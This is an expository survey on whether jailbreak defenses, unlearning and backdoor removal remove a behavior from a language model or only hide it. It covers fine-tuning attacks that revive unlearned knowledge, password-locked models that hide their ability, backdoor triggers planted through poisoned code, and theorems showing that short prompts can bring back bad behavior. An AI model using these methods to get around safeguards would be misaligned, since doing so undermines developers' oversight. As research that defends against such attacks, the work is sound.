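# Hard to find versus absent in jailbreak defense, unlearning and backdoor removal

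## The three defenses and what an attacker can change

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes produce things their developers want to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon, someone's private details, or faulty code whenever a request contains a planted phrase. Developers have three main defenses: training the model to refuse, trying to remove the underlying knowledge, and trying to remove behavior that somebody planted. Any of these can either remove the behavior from the model or leave it there but make it hard to bring out, and the two outcomes often look the same from outside.

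In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had learned the biographies of 200 fictional authors, so it could not have learned the facts elsewhere. They then applied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model, to ten of these authors. After enough unlearning, the model gave none of the names they asked for, such as the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The researchers then trained it for at most 47 more small updates on questions of the same form about other authors. The missing names came back, completely so for one of the three unlearning methods.

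Those extra questions did not contain the missing names. As a check, the researchers gave the same extra training to a model originally trained only on the other 190 authors, and it produced none of the missing names at any point. So the unlearned model must have held the names all along, even though the test questions did not elicit them.

With all three defenses, when a model stops showing a behavior, it is unclear whether the behavior is gone or only harder to find. Here, a behavior is *hard to find* if getting it from the defended model takes less effort than getting it from a model that never had it, and *absent* if it takes at least as much effort. The 190-author model is a never-trained comparison model (papers often say "retrained" or "oracle" model). Without it, nobody could have told whether the extra training had restored the names or taught them for the first time.

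### Where abilities and manners come from

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its *weights*, usually billions of numbers, set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. The software cuts a prompt into short pieces called tokens and looks up a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each one. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer uses its weights to turn the lists it receives into new ones, called *activations*. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's activations. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations last only while the model processes a particular text.

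Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's prediction is wrong. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, programming and whatever else the text contained, including any dangerous biology that the developers did not filter out. It continues whatever text it is given, and does not consistently help with requests or refuse them.

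Developers teach a model how to respond during post-training, by training it on examples of good answers or rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples is called *fine-tuning*, and it costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining costs. Refusal training and most unlearning are fine-tuning. The procedure that brought the authors' names back was also fine-tuning, so attackers and defenders often use the same tool.

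Post-training can add abilities as well as shape behavior. According to the same report, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. But most unlearning targets factual knowledge, which models still acquire mainly in pretraining.

### Jailbreaks, unlearning and backdoors

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. A model that declines a plain request for a dangerous recipe may answer when the request comes as fiction, in another language, or with a string of odd characters that a search program found. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on policy for openly released models, uses the word more broadly, for any bypass of built-in safeguards. A defense would succeed completely if no prompt got the behavior out, but nobody can check that. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025),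 in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so the worst behavior a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. In practice, researchers report an *attack success rate*, the share of test requests on which an attack gets the unwanted answer within a stated budget.

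Unlearning grew out of privacy law. European data protection rules, as Ren, Xing and colleagues note in *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, let people demand the erasure of their personal data. Erasing a row from a database is easy, but a model has no row to erase, because training spreads the influence of each document over many weights. Developers could retrain from scratch without the document, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) explains why they don't: at billions or trillions of weights the cost is prohibitive. Unlearning methods therefore fine-tune the finished model on two collections, a *forget set* of examples it should lose and a *retain set* on which it should stay as good as before. Most of them minimize a sum of the form

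L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

where the first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the second rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets how much the second counts. The simplest method, gradient ascent, takes the ordinary training objective for the forget set and reverses its sign, so that every update makes the original text less probable.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) states the usual standard for unlearning, which is that the resulting model should be indistinguishable from one trained only on the remaining data. This standard fits a privacy request, where the forget set is a known part of the training data. It fits less well when the aim is to remove a dangerous ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that the forget set is then a hand-picked collection that demonstrates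 the ability and need not match any documents the model trained on. Success in this case depends on whether an attacker can get the ability back and whether the model stays good at everything else.

A *backdoor* is behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. For example, someone could fill public code repositories with files in which an odd comment line always comes before code with a security hole. A model trained on those files may then write insecure code when a prompt contains that line and sound code otherwise. A few hundred malicious documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, and guarding against them takes far more work. Removal succeeds if the model treats a prompt that contains the trigger like the same prompt without it.

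Backdoors are especially hard to defend against. A developer who trains against jailbreaks knows which behavior to forbid, but not which prompts will elicit it. With a backdoor, the developer may not know the behavior or the trigger, while the attacker already has a prompt that works on the first try.

### What an attacker can change

How useful each of these defenses is depends on what the attacker can access. Che and colleagues distinguish attacks on the prompt, the activations and the weights, and different people have the access needed for each.

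| Who | Prompt | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | Yes | No | No |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Yes | No | Indirectly: the customer supplies examples, the provider runs the training |
| Anyone who downloads open weights, or steals closed ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker using a hosted model has the least access to it and faces the most obstacles. The provider can screen requests and answers with filters outside the model, and can close the account of someone who keeps attempting jailbreaks.

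A customer of a fine-tuning service sends the provider a file of examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them for the customer to use. The model stays closed, but the customer can still change its weights in a direction they choose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work in which researchers removed a closed model's safety training this way, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the risk extends to most commercial models because most come with such a service. Providers can inspect the file first, but the case of the fictitious authors shows that inspection can miss an attack. Yoon and colleagues point out that a provider might well block a file about the forgotten people, whereas the file that revived their names was about other people and looked harmless.

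An attacker who has the weights can change any part of the system. The filters are separate software, so the attacker can simply not run them, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls trivial. The attacker can also fine-tune against any protection built into the weights, for as long as they have the money and patience. *Tamper resistance* is how much of this a safeguard can withstand. A developer who learns of a problem can't recall the copies already released; *Beyond the Binary* describes this as having "no undo button". This applies to capable, current models too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones.

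In a *latent-space attack*, the attacker runs the model and alters its embeddings or activations partway through the computation, without changing the prompt's text or the weights. Apart from the developer's staff and approved testers, only someone who has the weights can do this, and that person could fine-tune the model instead. Latent-space attacks are therefore mainly useful as tests. They can probe what a model contains without training it on anything new, and Che and colleagues argue that they also help predict how well a model will resist prompts that nobody has tried yet.

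Any such test has to distinguish *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show what it already has, from teaching the model something or giving it the answer. Almost any model will recite a given name after enough fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues could rule out this explanation because their comparison model recited nothing after the same training.

### What a model is disposed to do and what it knows

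Refusal training, unlike unlearning, teaches a model to refuse certain kinds of request without needing to change the knowledge it would use to answer them. Lee and colleagues describe post-training with human feedback this way, as discouraging a model from using a capability on common inputs while leaving the capability intact. On this view, a jailbreak is a prompt for which the training fails to produce a refusal, so the model can still use what it knows to answer.

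Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from a model, but many methods called unlearning do less. Ren and colleagues divide the methods by intention into those meant to remove knowledge and those that leave it in place and only restrain the output, for example by training the model to answer "I don't know". *Position* (2026) criticizes loose use of the word and argues that methods in the second group should not be called unlearning. There is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. When Yoon and colleagues used refusal-style training to hide the authors, the names were far easier to recover than after unlearning meant to remove them.

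But unlearning that targets knowledge doesn't always remove it. Yoon and colleagues found that in their unlearned models, the stock phrasing of answers, such as "the full name of the author is", had dropped in probability more than the names themselves. Training on other authors restored the phrasing, and the names then came back too. The unlearning had mostly damaged the model's way of answering that sort of question, which is closer to a change of disposition than to a loss of knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar result for individual units in the network. In most of the models it examined, unlearning did more to strengthen influences that suppress the answer than to weaken those that produce it.

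Ren and colleagues also report that an unlearned model tends to fail an ordinary question when it appears next to one about forgotten material. We would not expect this failure in a model that had never been trained on the material. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forgotten material has become a signal that makes the model respond as if it lacked the knowledge, which means the model must still recognize the material.

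General damage to a model can also lower its score on the forget set. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found runs in which a model's performance collapsed on everything, including the retain set, and then recovered with further training. The collapsed model would look like a success if it were tested only on the forget set.

Whether this matters to a developer depends on what access an attacker has. According to another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a method that just suppresses the output can hold against attackers who have only prompt access, at least as long as they ask in ordinary ways. If an attacker has the weights, the developer has to remove the knowledge itself, which the survey describes as an unsolved problem for large models.

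The distinction is awkward to apply to backdoors. In the example of the odd comment line, the defender should not remove the model's knowledge of insecure code, because without it the model would be worse at spotting security holes. The backdoor is itself a disposition, a link from one trigger to one behavior. It is absent only if that link is gone, and a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot test for the link directly.

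## Three definitions of an absent behavior

Researchers have meant at least three things when they say a behavior is gone from a model. The *output definition* requires that no permitted input make the model produce the behavior. The *information definition* requires that the weights carry no information about it. The *comparison definition* requires that an attacker get the behavior from the defended model no more easily than from a comparison model never trained on it. The terms *hard to find* and *absent* follow the comparison definition, since one of the other two is nearly impossible to meet and the other is nearly impossible to measure.

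### No permitted input produces it

The output definition suits a developer who hosts a model and worries about what users will see. Fix a set of permitted inputs, say every prompt up to a certain length, and call a behavior absent if none of them produces it. Taken literally, ordinary language models fail this condition for every text there is. The network's last step computes a score z for each token in the vocabulary and passes the scores through a function called the softmax:

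p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so every token has a nonzero probability of coming next, whatever the prompt. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is usually tiny but never zero. For example, a model trained only on cookery books still assigns a nonzero probability to the text of a chemistry manual.

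A developer can make the probability of some texts exactly zero by changing how the software picks tokens. In top-k sampling, it draws only from the k most probable tokens, and in greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one, so most texts become impossible from a given prompt. But this setting isn't part of the weights, so anyone who runs the weights can change it back. There are also far too many prompts to check whether any of them still produces the behavior.

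The obvious fix is to require that the behavior be improbable rather than impossible, but this definition needs a probability threshold. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show how low that threshold can be. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fifty tokens at a time from *The Da Vinci Code*, a novel in its training data, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next fifty. As a baseline, they did the same with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff. Across the books they tested, the highest probability for any passage in the newer book was between 10^-27 and 10^-21, once they had removed quotations from older works.

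Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above its baseline, which is good evidence that the model had memorized them, but only 12.3% of the novel would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. For a passage with probability 10^-21, an attacker making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Under the output definition with any practical threshold, most of the novel would therefore count as absent, despite the evidence that the model had learned it. Cooper and colleagues ask how many attempts a string takes compared with similar text the model cannot have seen, because they conclude that it was never useful to ask whether a model can produce the string.

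### The weights carry no information about it

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, put the condition on the weights instead of the outputs. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Imagine a second world in which it is 1949, and run the same training and the same unlearning there. The weights from the two worlds will differ, because training involves chance. But if the unlearning worked, nobody could tell from the weights which world they came from. Formally,

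I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the weights after the original training, and U is the unlearning procedure. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the answer is worth one bit. Anyone who could read the right year off the unlearned weights nine times out of ten would show that at least 0.53 of that bit had survived.

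Where this condition holds, no attack on the weights can recover the answer, however large its budget. But the condition applies narrowly. Deeb and Roger limit it to questions that are practically impossible to guess, because general knowledge always narrows the possible answers. For example, a model with a rough idea of what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago. The condition also fits skills badly, because it is easy to imagine a world where the WHO was founded in a different year, but much harder to imagine one where only programming works differently.

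No one can measure the quantity directly either, because it describes many possible training runs and a tester has only one finished model. Deeb and Roger estimate it by attacking the model and checking whether the answers come back. If they do, and the attack cannot have taught them, the information was still there. A failed attack is only weak evidence that it was removed. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removal, since information that is hard enough to reach might do no harm. They still prefer removal as the target because robustness to jailbreaks is difficult to assess and testers tend to overestimate it.

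### It is no easier to get than from a model that never had it

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, state the comparison definition as a condition on fine-tuning attacks. Take the unlearned model and a second model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Fine-tune both in the same way, on the retain set and perhaps a few of the forgotten examples, then test both on the forgotten examples that the attack did not use. The unlearning succeeded if

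accuracy(attack(unlearned model)) ≤ accuracy(attack(retrained model))

They worked with small image classifiers, which are practical to retrain. Large language models rarely are, and Deeb and Roger name this as the main problem with measuring how fast a model relearns. The relearning time is meaningful only when compared with how long a model that never had the knowledge takes to learn it.

Suppose a developer trains a model until it no longer describes a certain laboratory procedure. An attacker's fine-tuning brings the description back after 20 steps, while the same fine-tuning takes 2,000 steps to produce it in a comparison model that was never trained on the procedure. The behavior is hard to find rather than absent, because although eliciting it once took no fine-tuning, the 20 steps it now takes are only 1% of the number needed to teach it from nothing.

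| Attacker's budget in the invented case | Defended model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | Fails | Fails |
| 100 steps | Succeeds | Fails |
| 5,000 steps | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Both models fail at 10 steps and succeed after 5,000, so a tester who checks only one of those budgets could wrongly conclude that the behavior was absent. The models differ only at budgets from 20 steps up to just under 2,000, so a tester needs the whole curve of success against budget.

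The difference is also a matter of degree. If a better defense raised the 20 steps to 1,900, the behavior would still count as hard to find, but the attacker would save only 5% of the steps needed to teach it. If the defense raised them to 6,000, the behavior would count as absent under this attack. That could be misleading because, as Deeb and Roger point out, some defenses work by slowing down fine-tuning. The knowledge might still be in the weights, and a different attack might bring it out in 20 steps.

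So the definition has to cover a range of attacks. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, supply a suitable quantity, which they call *reachability*:

Reach_B(θ) = sup_A E[ J(A_B(θ)) ]

Reachability is the best average score J that any procedure A from an agreed list can reach, starting from weights θ and staying within budget B. A behavior is absent, relative to that list, if the defended model's reachability is no higher than the comparison model's at every budget. The result can change when the list does, for example when fine-tuning is added to a list that had only prompts.

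Mao and colleagues study how models develop during training, not defenses, but one of their results bears on what a test of outputs can establish. Two saved copies of the open model OLMo, from different points in its training, both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same further training, which rewarded correct answers, the best run from one copy solved 8.5% and the best run from the other solved 55%.

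### Elicitation and teaching

In the invented case, the 20-step attack and the 2,000-step attack end in the same place, with a model that describes the procedure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell elicitation from teaching by how much information the model absorbs from the training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record its surprise at the right answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer. They add up these surprises and subtract what the finished model would incur on the same number of fresh examples:

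EDL = Σ_i ℓ_i − n · L_test

Here ℓ_i is the surprise at example i, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. The remainder is called the *excess description length*, and it estimates how many bits of generally useful information went from the examples into the weights. Training on random answers gives about zero, because nothing in them helps with new questions.

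As another invented example, suppose a model answers questions with four options. Its surprise is 2 bits per answer when it guesses and 0.1 bits after 100 examples. If it had the skill all along and one example was enough to bring it out, its surprises add up to 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits leaves 1.9 bits. If it had to learn the skill and kept guessing for the first 60 examples, its surprises add up to 60 × 2 + 40 × 0.1 = 124 bits, and the same subtraction leaves 114 bits. The scores at the start and finish are the same in both cases, but the model that had to learn the skill absorbed sixty times as much information from the examples.

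A single example can do so much because it may only have to select among things the model can already do. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One sample answer shows which kind the task calls for. Experiments are consistent with this explanation. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension and other tasks, and found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred weights can store at most a few thousand bits, which leaves little room for a new skill.

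The measure depends on the training procedure, so a tester has to use the same one when comparing two models. A model also learns the expected answer format early and quickly, which can look like a change in ability, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

To try to rule out teaching, Mao and colleagues train a model with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. In one experiment they took two copies of OLMo, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. They trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the responses, the later copy gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one 0.6. The best of the later copy's 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%, but the averages are fairer because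 picking out the best run requires knowing the right answers.

Even when rewards are random, the prompt can still help the model. When the researchers replaced the math questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction indicated which of the model's abilities to use, even though the prompt contained no problem to solve.

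### A password, an inference and a recital

The definitions disagree most clearly on cases where it is hard to say what the model itself contributes.

| Case | Output definition | Information definition | Comparison definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers only after a password | Present, if the password is a permitted input | Present | Present under fine-tuning, but a user without the password may find no difference |
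| The model can infer a deleted fact from facts it keeps | Present | Present | Absent, if the comparison model has the same supporting facts |
| The model recites text that the attacker supplied | Present | Absent | Absent |

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, a model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate the poor answers of one with 1 billion. Because the researchers installed the lock themselves, they knew the ability was there and didn't need a comparison model to prove it.

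They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks that call for long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Poor examples worked less well, however many they used. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) have since used password-locked models, including some built by a new method, to evaluate other elicitation techniques.

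If the password is ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, someone who can only send prompts and doesn't know the password has 10^50 possibilities to guess from. For them, the locked model may be no more useful than the weak one. A user who has seen the password can just type it. Any measure of the effort an attack takes must therefore include the effort of finding out what the attacker needs to know. Otherwise, typing the password would always count as the easiest attack on a locked model.

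**Inferences.** Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe a fictional family in which a developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and under the rules of this fictional world the deleted fact follows. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for *deep unlearning*. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts it lost, and R a set of rules such as "a husband's child is also the wife's child". The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

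k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where Ω, the deductive closure, contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them. They tested four unlearning methods on four models, the largest with 8 billion weights. The methods either left the target fact deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts, and this was for deleting a single fact.

Newer work chooses more precisely which facts to remove. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) search for chains of facts that lead to the target, such as the shared parents that make Ron and Ginny Weasley siblings in the Harry Potter novels. They then unlearn the target along with a small set of supporting facts that breaks every chain they found. In two current open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, this produced much deeper forgetting than removing the target alone and did less damage than removing every supporting fact.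 However, the method cannot break a chain that the search missed.

The family's secret is still present under the information definition as long as the supporting facts are, because those facts would have been different if Wyatt had had another mother. It may be absent under the comparison definition, because a model that never saw the deleted sentence but learned everything else could make the same deduction. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that not all knowledge of this kind should count as a failure of unlearning. I think both answers are reasonable, for different purposes. A developer who wants to keep people from learning the fact at all needs a stricter comparison model, one also trained without the supporting facts.

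Almost any capable model will repeat a paragraph if the prompt says "repeat after me" and then gives the paragraph. Cooper and colleagues tried this with 3,000 passages that OLMo 2 had probably trained on and 3,000 that it had not, and the model repeated both equally often. The output definition cannot distinguish this repetition from knowledge unless it restricts the prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues count only "reasonable" prompts, which do not themselves provide the ability. For translating single French words, they accept a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator, but not one that includes a French–English dictionary.

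Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, tried to replace this judgment with a count. They treat a text as memorized if some prompt with fewer tokens than the text makes the model produce it, on the theory that the remaining information must come from the weights. Cooper and colleagues found a counterexample using Llama 2 13B. The method found a shorter prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model was trained. A short prompt can apparently make a fluent model produce an ordinary sentence it has never seen.

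Attacks on embeddings carry the same risk. According to Ren and colleagues, an attacker who can adjust the embeddings freely can make a model output almost anything, including knowledge it never had. In all these cases, under the comparison definition, an attack that works equally well on a model that never had the text provides no evidence about what the defended model retained. Where no such model exists, Cooper and colleagues keep the model and change the text, as they did with the two novels. This works for passages that a model may have memorized, but a low score does not show that a passage is absent. It is also less clear what the matching control for a skill would be.

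### Secrecy in cryptography

Cryptographers also distinguish between information that is absent and information that takes too much computation to recover. A cipher has *information-theoretic secrecy* if the encrypted message reveals nothing about the original, even to an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. The one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length, achieves this. Most ciphers in everyday use offer only *computational secrecy*, meaning that the encrypted text contains enough information to determine the message, but nobody has enough computing power to recover it without the key.

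Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, connect the two ideas by counting only the information that a limited reader can use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of prediction methods available to the reader, and H_V is the lowest average surprise any of them can achieve, either with X or without it. If V contains every possible method, the difference between the two values of H_V is ordinary mutual information. For a reader with realistic computing power, an opponent's encrypted plans contain almost no usable information until somebody decrypts them, even though decryption adds no information in the ordinary sense.

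The information definition corresponds to information-theoretic secrecy. The comparison definition is closer to how cryptographers judge computational secrecy. They measure how much better an attacker with limited computing power does against the real cipher than against an idealized one. In the comparison definition, the never-trained model replaces the idealized cipher. A document stored in a model's weights only in strongly encrypted form, with no key, would fail the information definition but could still pass the comparison definition.

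But the analogy may overstate the security of current defenses. The designer of a cipher can choose the length of the key, and each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. Developers have no comparable way to set the difficulty of attacking refusal training or unlearning, and no argument that ties this difficulty to a well-studied hard problem. Hidden abilities are also not locked independently. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model to bring out one hidden ability, abilities locked with different passwords sometimes came out too, whereas in a good cipher, reading one message does not help with a message under another key. A password-locked model keeps its ability intact, and the password only selects it, so fine-tuning can bypass the password.

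Absence also differs from perfect secrecy, the cryptographic ideal. Without the key, no amount of work recovers a message encrypted with a one-time pad, but an attacker can teach a model a skill it never had, which takes 2,000 steps in the invented case. The parallel holds only for facts that nobody could guess or look up, such as a private person's birthday.

### Exact unlearning

In Ren and colleagues' summary, the European right to erasure, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, applies when personal data is no longer necessary, when it was processed unlawfully, or when the person withdraws consent. Its technical counterpart is *exact unlearning*, which eliminates all influence of the forget set on the model. Retraining from scratch without that data achieves this.

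Siddiqui and colleagues describe a less compute-intensive method. The developer splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only some of the models. In the worst case this still takes too much compute, and the combined system sometimes performs worse than a single model.

Exact unlearning produces the comparison model itself, one never trained on the removed documents, so it automatically meets the comparison definition. But removing documents doesn't guarantee that a behavior is absent. A model retrained without someone's letter may still give their address if a newspaper in the remaining training data printed it. Siddiqui and colleagues add that, for a dangerous ability, it is hard to say where permissible biology ends.

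Exact unlearning also requires more than absence, because the model has to match the retrained one in everything it does. A model that lost both the laboratory procedure and its French would meet the standard for absence but fail exact unlearning, since the retrained model would still know French. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, whereas a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to control the model's outputs. Controlling outputs can be enough only while the weights stay private.

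## Whether a prompt can always bring a behavior back

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, users can still write prompts, and two theorems address whether the right input can always undo the developer's work. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved, under a strong assumption about what a model is, that a few sentences can bring back any behavior the model still has some chance of showing. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that in most modern language models every output has an input that produces it, but their result does not apply to ordinary prompts.

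### A good component and a bad one

Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of two components, one that writes badly behaved text and one that writes well-behaved text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives to a text when no prompt comes before it, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good components, and α is the weight of the bad one. This is like flipping a biased coin to choose one of two authors, who then writes the whole text. The result of the flip is hidden, but the first few sentences show which author is probably writing. When those sentences come from a user's prompt, the model continues as the author who probably wrote them.

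The speed of this depends on how different the two authors are. Take a text by the bad component and look at each new sentence. The quantity β is a lower limit on the average of

log [ P₋(new sentence | text so far) / P₊(new sentence | text so far) ]

With natural logarithms, β = 5 means a typical sentence from the bad component is at least 148 times as probable under that component as under the good one.

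Wolf and colleagues also give every sentence a behavior score from −1 to +1, and assume that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. Their theorem is that, for any small ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The proof is an application of Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the bad component is writing are

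α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

With no prompt, the second fraction is 1, and each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies it by about e^β. After n sentences it is about e^(βn), which eventually outweighs any fixed α, however small. Because βn is an average over the texts the bad component might write, at least one of those texts must reach it, so a suitable prompt exists. The terms with ε and 4 add enough length to the prompt to make the good component's remaining influence negligible.

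### How many sentences it takes

Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Meta's Llama models and behaviors such as agreeableness. At log 1/α = 18, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. If every sentence of the prompt contributes exactly β = 5, the weight changes as follows.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
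| 0 | 1 in 66 million |
| 1 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

For ε = 0.1, the guaranteed length is about 4.3 sentences. If better training squared α, the bad component would start at about one in four quadrillion, but the guaranteed length would rise only to about 7.9 sentences because it depends on the logarithm of α. As long as β stays above zero, the theorem applies unless α = 0.

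Some common protections help just as little in this framework. If a developer samples 100 answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence at β = 5. An opening instruction that asks for good behavior lengthens the attack roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for the good component, so an attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt.

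### The test on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the bad component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a model already trained to behave well, on disagreeable statements. They then prompted the original model with increasing amounts of text written by the copy. The two models' predictions grew closer, and the original began producing disagreeable statements after about three sentences, close to the number they had estimated from α and β. Adding the model's default instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

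However, the result depended on the layout of the prompt. In this test, the copy separated its statements with the markers that divide turns in a chat. To estimate β, the researchers needed the chat model to keep behaving well, so they used a copy with ordinary line breaks between statements, which the chat model resisted. A theory with a single α and β for each behavior does not explain why the layout should change the result. The behaviors were also mild, limited to opinions and manners that need no special knowledge.

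Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on a pretrained model that had not been through refusal-style training. Its estimated β was about a fifth of the chat model's for both behaviors they tried. They conjecture that this kind of training lowers α but raises β, so the model shows the bad behavior less often unprompted but switches to it more sharply when prompted. In an invented example, training raises log 1/α from 5 to 18 and β from 1 to 5. Without a prompt, the bad component's weight falls from about 0.7% to one in 66 million. But the attack length guaranteed to suffice, again for ε = 0.1, also falls, from 8.7 sentences to 4.3.

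The conjecture is still open. The best later evidence comes from *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024), which fits a similar rule to how models respond as the number of examples in a prompt grows. The rule separates a behavior's starting probability from how readily examples bring it out. A comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B found that post-training had reduced the starting probability of harmful behavior, but not how well the model picked it up from examples. This supports the first half of the conjecture. It does not show the surprising second half, that post-training makes the behavior easier to bring out.

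Arora and colleagues also found signs that enough fine-tuning can remove knowledge as well as lower α. They trained small models on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on text from only one. Light fine-tuning mostly changed the probability the models initially assigned to each source. Heavier fine-tuning also made the models worse at predicting text from the other four, even with examples in the prompt, which looks more like losing knowledge than hiding it. But their largest fine-tuning runs used as much data as five passes over the pretraining set, and refusal training normally uses a tiny fraction of that.

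### What the mixture takes for granted

The mixture formula implies that the model gives every text, however long, at least α times the probability that the bad component gives it. Training on text from many sources, some of them bad, doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model gives each badly behaved sentence a tenth of the probability that the bad component gives it. After eight such sentences, the model's probability for the text is 100 million times lower than the bad component's, which rules out a bad component with a weight of one in 66 million. If the gap keeps growing with the length of the text, no fixed α fits this model, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

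Much of the conclusion therefore follows directly from the assumption. A model that fits the assumption can resist bad text only up to a total fixed in advance, and a long enough prompt will always exceed that total. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how far real models decompose in this way to future work, and their own measurements give some reason to doubt that they do. With ordinary line breaks, the log ratio between the stand-in and the chat model stayed at about 20 for each new sentence, so the total passed even the highest estimate of log 1/α by the second sentence. That stand-in cannot have been a component of the chat model with a weight in the measured range, though a different bad component might be.

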